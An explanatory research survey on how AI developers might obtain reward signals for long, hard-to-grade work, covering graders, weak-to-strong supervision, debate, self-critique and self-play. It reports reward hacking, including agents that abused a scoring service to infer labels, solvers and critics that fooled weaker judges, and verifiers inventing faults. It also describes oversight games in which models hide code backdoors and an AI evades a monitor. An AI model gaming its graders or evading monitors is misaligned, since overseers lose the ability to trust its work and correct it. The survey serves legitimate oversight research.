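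If followers could get reliable grades for long work from a stronger model while the leader had none, the gap between them should shrink. Raschka's figures show no clear trend. At release, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Ergo 175 days. This is a weak test, because the index doesn't measure month-long work, where the effect would show.

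### Whether a stronger model grades better

General ability helps with grading. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes training a small model by rewarding it for answers to which a second model gave a high probability. The small model stayed the same while the researchers tried eight versions of the second, with up to four billion parameters. The gains generally rose with the second model's size, though not at every step. The Qwen Team's comparison of graders on whole software projects also suggests that general ability helps.

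Smaller graders can sometimes match or beat larger ones, though. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), graders with three and four billion parameters trained a chat model as well as a grader with eight billion did, when all three had learned from the same human preferences. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a verifier with four billion parameters that learned from records of agents' attempts with the failures marked. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, the chosen attempts succeeded on 90.2% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger Google model, reached 84.3% when choosing from the same attempts. On a second software benchmark, Scout reached 78.0% and Gemini 75.8%.

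Training a model to find failures can therefore make up for a large gap in general ability. This helps a leading developer that has no stronger model to use as a grader, provided someone can label the failures. For month-long reports, labeling them requires the expert review that developers hoped to avoid.

### Making an equal grader stronger

A leader can also give its grader advantages that the generator lacked, the simplest being more computing time. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained verifiers to pick the one correct program out of two to five candidates without running any of them. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 62.7% of the time across four tests when its training allowed about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per verdict, and 80.5% of the time when it allowed about 16,000. Each training step with the larger allowance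 took over four times as much computing time.

*VeriHarness* (2026) spends extra time checking reports, spreadsheets and software patches. A copy of the model that did the work examines ten attempts at each task and checks individual claims against evidence. Having several attempts helps because the places where they disagree are good places to look for mistakes, and in reinforcement learning the developer already has them. Mistakes that appear in every attempt stay hidden. *VeriHarness* produces a finished document with a record of the checks, but no score for each attempt, and it leaves turning the checks into a training reward to future work.

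Using several graders is another option. If five graders each judge correctly 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if all five make the same mistake in 15% of cases and their remaining errors are independent, the vote is right only 84% of the time, even though each grader is still right 75% of the time. Adding more graders could not raise this past 85%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that capable models resemble one another. Asking the same model repeatedly is even weaker. In *Aletheia*, taking the most common of several verdicts brought only modest gains.

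A reference solution gives a grader new information, while more time and more graders only make better use of what is already in the work. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes this privileged information from auxiliary information, such as a critique or a record of a program's run, which anyone can produce from the problem and the solution. Auxiliary information saves the grader effort but adds no facts. An expert's own market study is a poor answer key, but it can still supply facts that any good study should have found, such as a competitor's patent or a pending regulation.

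The passage of time gives a grader privileged information, such as the result of the old drug trial in Greenblatt's ranking. A developer could give an agent only documents from before 2024, ask for a market study as of that date, and score its forecasts against what customers later bought. The method has serious limits, because the agent may remember the outcome from its training data and cannot interview the customers of 2024. If it recommends a product that nobody launched, there is also no outcome to score.

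Luck is harder to remove. Scoring 64 forecasts against one product launch that succeeded by luck rewards every forecast that happened to predict success. More forecasts of the same launch don't help, so the developer needs many different past projects. Hindsight also works within a single project. If an agent spends its third week undoing decisions from the first, a grader that sees the whole record can mark those decisions down. Yao and colleagues' rubrics used this kind of hindsight, since a model wrote them after seeing which earlier attempts passed.

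For an open-ended deliverable, a developer can always buy more computing time and more graders. It can also check some of the facts against references, and check forecasts against what later happened, as well as projects old enough to have a measurable result. None of these settles whether a new recommendation is good.

### What a weaker grader can teach

Eventually a leader may have to rely on graders weaker than its generator, including people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Their measure was the performance gap recovered,

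PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is that of the strong model trained on weak labels, and C is that of the strong model trained on correct ones. If W is 60%, S is 70% and C is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A strong model that merely copied its supervisor would score 0.

The strong models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Adding a training term that favoured GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. The task in the study closest to grading open-ended work was reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. On that task, the strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

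Burns and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that the weak labels only need to show the strong model which of its existing abilities the task calls for. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* offers a related explanation, that the supervisor and student know different things, so a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. Under either explanation, the optimistic result applies to skills that a model has but does not yet use. Training on month-long tasks is supposed to build skills that the model lacks, so there is less reason to expect a weak grader to be enough.

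A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels also learns the weaker model's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's real accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to predict the errors in the labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports something similar for RL with noisy or substitute rewards. Whether a model generalised depended on how soon its training reward stopped rising, and models did better if they had first been trained on written-out reasoning.

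Later work has closed much of the gap in some settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The weak and strong models were both small, with half a billion and four billion parameters. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4.0 in Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

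The agents made progress partly because they could check their PGR with a scoring service whenever they wanted. Some also abused the service by changing one answer at a time to work out the correct labels from the score. A developer grading month-long work would have no such service, and so no easy way to learn which of these methods had worked.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, that a student grader's advantage over its teacher can shrink or reverse on unfamiliar data. They trained graders with eight billion parameters on labels from much smaller ones, then tested them on preferences collected by other people in other ways. In one case, a student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on familiar data but by only 0.52 on a different set. In another, the student did better than its teacher on familiar data and slightly worse on other data. Keeping the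 student's internal representations close to their original state usually helped, but not for every pair of datasets. All of these datasets contained short chat answers, and a grader trained on short work would face a much larger change in data if it had to judge a month of work.

### Weaker graders against stronger generators

Burns and colleagues' weak labels contained honest mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the stronger model is trying to get past the weaker one. They used four games:

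- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer by discussion and voting.
- **Debate.** A judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides malicious behaviour in a program, and another inspects the program.
- **Wargames.** An AI in a simulated company tries to escape a monitor, and a third model narrates what happens.

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale that chess uses. The overseer's chance of winning is

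p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the opponent's. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from people's votes on chatbot answers. From the lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points more able in general. The answers were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so even the best of these figures is close to chance.

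The code game most resembles grading. As models got stronger, they improved more at hiding backdoors than at finding them, but mainly because their altered programs worked more often. Among backdoors that worked, the ones stronger models wrote were no harder to spot. In the actual games, even the strongest opponents did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% figure is only as reliable as the fitted lines. The researchers also told the models to deceive, whereas an agent in training would learn to deceive by being rewarded for it.

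*Aletheia* separates two things that happen as a generator improves. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained their verifiers on programs by models with six to nine billion parameters. They then tested them on programs by larger relatives of those models, with 27 to 70 billion. In another test, the wrong programs were nearly right and passed 70% to 90% of the test cases. The results for the best 14-billion-parameter verifier were:

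| Test | Picked the correct program | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Programs like those in training | 88.0% | 0.60 |
| Programs by stronger generators | 83.7% | 0.60 |
| Nearly correct rivals | 66.8% | 0.31 |
| Random choice | 32.1% | 0 |

Using a stronger generator made little difference to the verifier's accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when the wrong programs were nearly correct. With no ties, a tau of 0.31 would mean ordering about 65% of pairs correctly, against 80% for a tau of 0.60. The test with stronger generators kept the comparisons easy, since every wrong program in it failed at least half of the test cases. In training, an improving agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so better generators and closer comparisons come together. The result for nearly correct programs is therefore the better guide to what a weak grader would face, and even there the verifier did twice as well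 as chance. The programs it judged averaged fewer than 300 tokens, perhaps a page of code.

### When each generation grades the next

A leading developer without a stronger model to use as a grader might still make progress in small steps. Today's model, which people have checked, grades the training of a slightly better one, which then grades the next. No grader has to judge work far beyond its own, and the chain could in principle extend to tasks that take a month or longer.

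Engels and colleagues analysed such chains on the assumption that every link has to hold, so that the chances multiply. Suppose that overseers and opponents gain equally from general ability. Let D be the total distance to cover, n the number of steps, and a the overseer's rating advantage over an equally able opponent. The chance of success is then

p = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n

With D = 400, the formula gives:

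| Number of steps | No advantage (a = 0) | Overseer ahead (a = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Dividing the distance into steps helps only if overseeing is easier than evading at equal ability, and even then too many steps make things worse. The chain argument therefore depends on checking being easier than doing, and gives no independent reason to believe that it is. For open-ended work, the checking ratio may well be above 1, so a leader could be in the first column.

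Burns and colleagues passed labels up through a chain of models of intermediate size. This made the final model much better at chess puzzles, slightly better at language questions, and no better at reward modelling.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built the most successful chain, also on chess puzzles. It started with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters and ended with one of 14 billion. At each link they trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity which of the teacher's answers were correct, and kept only the answers it rated most likely to be correct. The last model solved 48.2% of new puzzles. Training that model directly on the first model's filtered answers gave 44.1%, and a chain without the filter gave 39.1%. The filtered chain also did better than training on correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles, which gave 40.0%.

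Most of that last advantage came from which puzzles the filter chose. In the one-step version, replacing the teacher's answers with the official ones for the same puzzles only changed the result from 44.1% to 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, though difficulty alone could not explain the larger models' gains. The filter also needs puzzles with known answers to learn from. The researchers ran their chain on chess because a huge public collection of solved puzzles let them train filters and students repeatedly, and nobody has a comparable collection of graded month-long projects. A filter trained on one kind of question also worked less well when the form of the task changed.

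A filter that takes less compute keeps only the questions on which two weak models agree. On general-knowledge quizzes, it raised the accuracy of the larger OLMo models by about two points over random selection but lowered that of the larger Qwen models by about one.

When each model grades the next, errors can build up or cancel out. Suppose each generation learns to detect 95% of the kinds of flaw its grader detected, and no others. After ten generations, the graders would detect about 60% of what the first did. But the students in these experiments often outdid their teachers, which suggests that a new model may also use what it learned elsewhere to detect flaws its grader missed. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and acknowledge that dependence between steps could help or hurt. The harmful case is a flaw that every generation rewards, such as unearned confidence in a forecast,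 because each grader then comes from a model that earned its scores partly by having that flaw.

None of these experiments shows a link holding on work longer than a few hours. The labels were for quiz questions, chess moves, chat answers and short programs, and the oversight games were brief. *VeriHarness* deals with longer professional documents, but its grader is the same model as its generator, and the grades aren't used to train it. Testing one link would not be expensive. A developer could have last year's best model grade 200 deliverables that this year's best model produced on month-long tasks, and pay experts $150 an hour to spend eight hours grading each, for a total of $240,000. The result would show whether the older model's grades agree with the experts' before any training. A second round, after the new model had trained against those grades, would show whether they still agreed.

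## Can models supply the signal by criticising their own work?

A developer with no stronger grader can still have a model review its own output. The training loop has five steps:

1. The model produces a draft.
2. The same model, under different instructions, criticises the draft.
3. The model revises the draft in response.
4. A grader, which may be the same model again, scores the draft and the revision.
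5. Training makes the better version more likely next time.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a critique method for tasks that have no checkable answer. To score whether a critique helped, it considers the draft, the critique and the revision together, because a sound critique can ask for something the writer is unable to do, and a revision may be good for reasons unrelated to the critique. The method trains the writer and the critic in turn, so that the advice continues to suit what the writer can do.

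### Where new information comes in

An agent that runs tests during a software project gets new information from the computer, but one that rereads its own market study learns nothing new about the market. Rereading can still improve the study if spotting a flaw is easier than avoiding it. For instance, a model that quotes two different prices for one product, 40 pages apart, may well notice when told to look for contradictions. But if it wrongly believes that a competitor's patent lasts until 2035, it will approve every draft with that date and object to any draft with the right one, so training on its criticism will strengthen the mistake.

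Some arithmetic shows when revision pays. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, c the chance that revision corrects a wrong one, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The share that is right after revision is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than a only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). When half the drafts are right, the model only has to correct more often than it spoils. When 95% are right, it has to correct wrong drafts at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The better a model is at a task, the more reliable its self-criticism has to be.

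Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time fell short of this. GPT-4 answered 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems correctly, but its score fell to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once and 89.0% after it reviewed them twice. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, which sets s to zero, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues also had three copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's answers over two rounds. This took nine responses and gave 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% from taking the most common of nine separate answers.

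Those models had no special training in criticism. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes how to add it by training a model first to imitate written critiques and then with reinforcement learning, so that one model can answer or criticise depending on its instructions. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that internal feedback cannot supply a fact the model lacks. Its evidence on blind spots comes mainly from studies published in 2024, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

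Even if a model improves by criticising its own work, the gains may eventually stop. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a theory in which repeated self-improvement makes a model's ability to produce and its ability to judge converge. The model can learn from its own criticism only while it judges better than it writes, and each round of training narrows that gap.

### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

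Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this advantage in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their models wrote short summaries of some aspect of a text. The researchers compared the average summary with the better of two. They chose the better one either by the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw or by how severe people found the flaws that the model's written critiques pointed out.

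Summaries chosen by either method were better than average, so the models had knowledge that they used in judging but not in writing. The same held on four artificial tasks, except where a model could not do the task at all. For summaries, choosing by the model's estimate alone worked better than choosing by its critiques, which suggests that the model could detect some poor summaries without being able to explain what was wrong with them. This gap persisted in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, choosing by critiques worked better.

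Jan Leike, who worked on the study, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the gap was surprisingly small and that his team had since struggled to find a clean example of it in toy tasks or code. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models grew. Training needs only a score, so an estimate without reasons might be enough for that purpose. But a reviewer could confirm such a score only by bringing in information from outside the loop.

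Saunders and colleagues' models helped human reviewers find flaws in summaries. When the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, reviewers working alone found it 27% of the time, and those who saw eight critiques by a model found it 45% of the time. The share of their objections that were valid barely changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to find faults improved faster. The researchers had not used reinforcement learning and did not know whether this would hold with it. The task was also easy, taking people ten minutes at most.

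Similar help could be more useful on long work. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read 20 of a report's 200 parts had a 35% chance of seeing any of its four flaws. Suppose a critic model reads all 200 parts, has a 50% chance of flagging each flaw, and raises 20 false alarms. The reviewer would then check about 22 parts, with a 94% chance that they include at least one flaw. This assumes the critic's misses are random, not systematic.

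*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which critiques by models helped people find bugs in code, but notes that such critics are imperfect because they also invent problems. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the benefits of people working with AI depend heavily on the task.

### Critics that learn from results

Some recent methods keep an outside result in the reward. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic that an agent can consult partway through a task. The agent itself does not change during this training, and the critic learns from how the agent's attempts finally turn out. *AudioRSI* (2026), which concerns models that reason about sound, uses

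total reward = outcome reward + α × self-critique reward

where α sets the weight of the self-critique. A copy of the model compares several lines of reasoning in pairs, and each earns its average result against the others. The outcome reward keeps the model accurate, and the self-critique separates lines of reasoning that the outcome treats as equal.

A month-long market study has no quick outcome, so self-critique would be the only signal left. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines such methods, including one in which a model scores its own answers from 0 to 5 against a rubric and then trains on the scored answers. As the title indicates, training a model towards its own standards can entrench bad ones.

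The model may also write a poor rubric. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing down what counts as acceptable is a kind of production. Models that can judge whether a given answer is acceptable still leave out acceptable answers when asked to list them all. A model that writes its own rubric for market studies would therefore probably mark down some good studies of a kind it did not think of, even if it would have recognised them as good if shown them without the rubric.

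### The olympiad result

Written mathematical proofs are the best case for training on criticism. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and gave no answer to the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, writing pages of ordinary prose. Three former medallists graded the proofs.

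The team presented this as progress on hard-to-verify work. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, project lead Alex Wei said that early improvement on such tasks had excited the team. They had avoided formal proof languages because informal reasoning applies to much more of the world. Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that OpenAI was working on grading answers that have no single correct form, and was applying that work beyond mathematics. The interviews don't explain how the grading worked, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it would carry over to other fields.

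A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* questioned whether mathematical proofs are good examples of hard-to-verify tasks. Epoch AI argued in *We Didn’t Learn Much from the IMO* that the five solved problems were easy to medium and needed no new capabilities. The objection about difficulty is much weaker now, since AI has gone on to prove far harder theorems. But machine-checked proofs are no evidence that models can grade written arguments.

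### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains on its own criticism

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors. They collected 17,503 problems, had a model write proofs for them, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults and predict its score, with a higher reward the closer the prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

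Under this reward, a verifier could earn full marks by correctly predicting a low score while inventing faults to justify it. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier, without changing how accurately the verifier predicted scores.

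The team then trained a generator to write a proof followed by a review of it. At first the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them, much as Huang and colleagues would have predicted. The team's remedy was the reward

R = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × Q

where P is the verifier's score for the proof, A is how closely the generator's own score matches it, and Q is the quality of the self-review. A worthless proof that the generator calls perfect earns nothing, but one that it correctly and convincingly calls worthless earns 0.24. A proof with small gaps earns 0.62 if the generator admits them and at most 0.50 if it claims perfection. The best strategy is to find the gaps and repair them before finishing.

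As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the team needed new labels. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. Proofs with confirmed faults got a low score, and proofs in which no run found a genuine fault got full marks. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the mathematicians entirely, so the signal added after their early scores came from computing time. The team found that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgment.

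Running a verifier repeatedly can find only the flaws it is able to detect. If a single run finds a certain flaw one time in five, the chance that 64 independent runs all miss it is less than one in a million. If the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, 64 runs are no better than one. Repetition also increases false alarms. If each run had a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, the proof would pass all 64 runs only about 4% of the time.

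On the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. In each further round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its reviews, and wrote one revised proof for every pair, producing up to 512 new proofs. It stopped after 16 rounds, or sooner if a proof passed all 64 of its reviews. Mathematicians then marked its best proofs. It solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human scored 90. The hardest olympiad problems remained difficult for it.

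Later proof graders use related methods. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes one that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. The grader scored 82.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, and did substantially better than GPT-5.5. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader of written proofs on examples labelled by the proof-checking software Lean rather than by experts.

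### Why a proof is easier to grade than a report

A grader can judge a written proof from the text alone by checking whether each step follows from the ones before it, without interviewing customers or waiting for sales figures. Mathematicians also agree closely on the standard. Wei told Scientific American that it is easier to reach consensus on a proof than on a poem, and the three medallists agreed on every proof by OpenAI's model. If they had disagreed, someone could in principle have translated the proof into a formal language and run a checker.

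One confirmed gap in the reasoning is also enough to show that a proof is incomplete. Epoch AI's *What Will the IMO Tell Us About AI Math Capabilities?* explains that olympiad graders give partial credit sparingly, and that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point out of seven. This standard suits a critic, which only has to find one real fault. Every month-long market study has faults, so its grader has to decide how much each one matters. The rule of accepting only work that survives eight reviews would reject nearly all such studies.

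Olympiad proofs are also short. Wei estimated that a gifted student needs about an hour and a half per problem, while a piece of research mathematics takes perhaps 1,500 hours. Noam Brown, the third member of the team, told Sequoia Capital that testing a model that thinks for a month takes a month. A perfect critic would not shorten that wait, though it could review partial work along the way.

### What debate promises in theory

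*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes having two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. Training rewards whichever model the judge believes, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose a report rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, down to a million basic facts. No judge could check them all. But a critic can pick the claim it considers false, then the false support for that claim, and after six such choices the dispute is about one fact that the judge can look up. Irving and his co-authors proved a general version of this. A judge with limited time who reads a single answer can settle the problems in NP. If the judge instead watches a debate whose length grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and both sides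 play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. That class includes perfect play in many board games.

Real debaters do not play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) designs a debate that the honest side can win with limited computing, even against an opponent with far more. A dishonest debater can also break an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent knows one is false but cannot find it. To address this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the opponent assign a probability to each claim, and the first debater must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction. An honest opponent can then always defeat a false argument, but a true argument can win only if it is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the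 probabilities do not overturn the conclusion.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises reading the PSPACE theorem as a guarantee that people could supervise models able to solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research should focus on learning. The theorem shows that good play in a debate would reveal the truth, but not that training leads models to play well, which is what matters for the verification bottleneck.

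### What judges do with a debate

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both on little-known scientific and technical subjects, with 507 human judgments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short speeches each. Judges picked the true statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. A coin toss would give 50%, so the judges were not very accurate even after the debate. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, to 60.0%.

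Debate helped model judges less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether a critic helps. One model answers a programming or logic problem, and a critic of equal strength may agree or disagree. Adding the critic raised F1 by between 7 and 16 points in three of five pairs of models. In those three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In the other two pairs, the critic was not clearly better than the judge, and adding it made no difference.

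Where debate worked, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers, cutting false passes by 7 to 10 percentage points without making judges reject many more right answers. When good work is rare, false passes do more damage than false rejections. One critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Elasky and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments, gains were largest when only the debaters could read the text, and smaller when the judge could read it too. So part of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence. This may help on long tasks, since an agent that has worked for a month has seen much that its judge has not. But the critic would need to have seen it too, and repeating the month's research would bring the checking ratio close to 1.

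### Training with a debating critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed throughout training, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of judgements in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

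Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, as in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there through many more training steps. The best accuracy without the critic was 72.6%, and training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because a developer who lacks the true answers cannot know when to stop training. This is the clearest evidence that a model's criticism of its own work can add signal.

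The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, and the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. Anyone could notice a critic that always wins, even without knowing the right answers, but it would be much harder to notice one that wins half the time for bad reasons. Kenton and colleagues say that a 2026 study by Wells and others saw accuracy rise while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections, and they attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the easier problems in that one. They also concede that the word limit prevents more detailed arguments that might help the judge. An objection to a month-long report would often need more than 150 words.

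### Disputes about taste and forecasts

A judge can confirm an objection in mathematics or code, but no fact settles which of two designs looks better. Saunders and colleagues warned that critiques may not make sense as a training signal where reviewers have different preferences, although a good critic could still help each reviewer find the faults they care about.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, staged debates on 145 questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Before each debate, they described a judge likely to disagree with the model and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but another model rated their arguments higher when they argued against their beliefs. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker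 had an advantage. The judge's accuracy can't be measured on questions without a correct answer, so experiments of this kind can't show that debate makes judgments of taste more accurate.

Forecasts have right answers, but the answers arrive too late to help the judge. A critic can show that a sales projection uses last year's price or counts some customers twice, and the judge can confirm it. Once the two sides agree on the facts, they may still disagree about whether a rival will cut its prices next spring, which neither knows. The reward then goes to whichever side sounds more convincing. Training on debates could remove a lot of ordinary mistakes from month-long reports, but after that the judge's verdicts would be a poor guide to which recommendation was better.

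## Can self-play supply the signal?

In self-play, a model competes against copies of itself, and the result of each contest is the reward signal. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started with random play and knew only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess and shogi, and it beat a world-champion program in each of the three games.

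AlphaZero learned to estimate how promising each move was and who was likely to win from any position. It used these estimates to search through possible continuations, and learned better estimates from the games that followed. Nobody had to grade a move. This worked because three conditions held:

1. The rules determine the winner at no cost.
2. The opponent is always well matched.
3. Winning is exactly what the developers wanted.

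A matched opponent matters because a player that lost every game would learn nothing, like an agent that fails every attempt at a task. A copy of the player is always an equal, so the games get harder as the player improves. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that in certain two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play provably leads to optimal play, given enough compute and a large enough model.

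The skill is narrow, though. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The optimists' reply therefore works only if language models meet the three conditions across a wide range of work.

### Problems that a model sets itself

Programming is the easiest place to try this, because a computer can run code and record what happens. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose and solve coding tasks. The model has to work out a program's output from its input, find an input that would make a program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the proposed program to get the true output. The system discards programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give different outputs when run twice.

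The solver earns a point for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but earns nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. This rule takes the place of the evenly matched opponent in chess, because without it the proposer could keep setting trivial or impossible tasks.

Zhao and colleagues started the system with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems collected by people scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, but a Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on collected problems. Tasks the models made themselves were therefore about as good for training as human-made ones, but not reliably better.

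### Planting bugs and repairing them

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) start from real codebases because they argue that someone who could only experiment with Python would learn everything about the language but very little about real software. In one role, their model plants a bug by removing code or undoing an old change, then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the bug and that some fail after it. In the other role, the model receives the broken code and the original tests, and has to make the tests pass. Its failed repairs can become new bugs to fix.

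The model's scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It consistently scored higher than a copy trained on the same codebases with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or checked.

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the method with a different model and got a much smaller gain, from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Their experiments were small and started from 101 real issues, which may explain part of the difference. The model also tried to repair each of 63 planted bugs four times. It failed every time on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on three, so it could learn nothing from 79% of them. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once. When the weaker model learned from such repairs before practising on bugs it could sometimes fix, it reached 31.7%. A developer at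 the frontier has no stronger model to provide these repairs.

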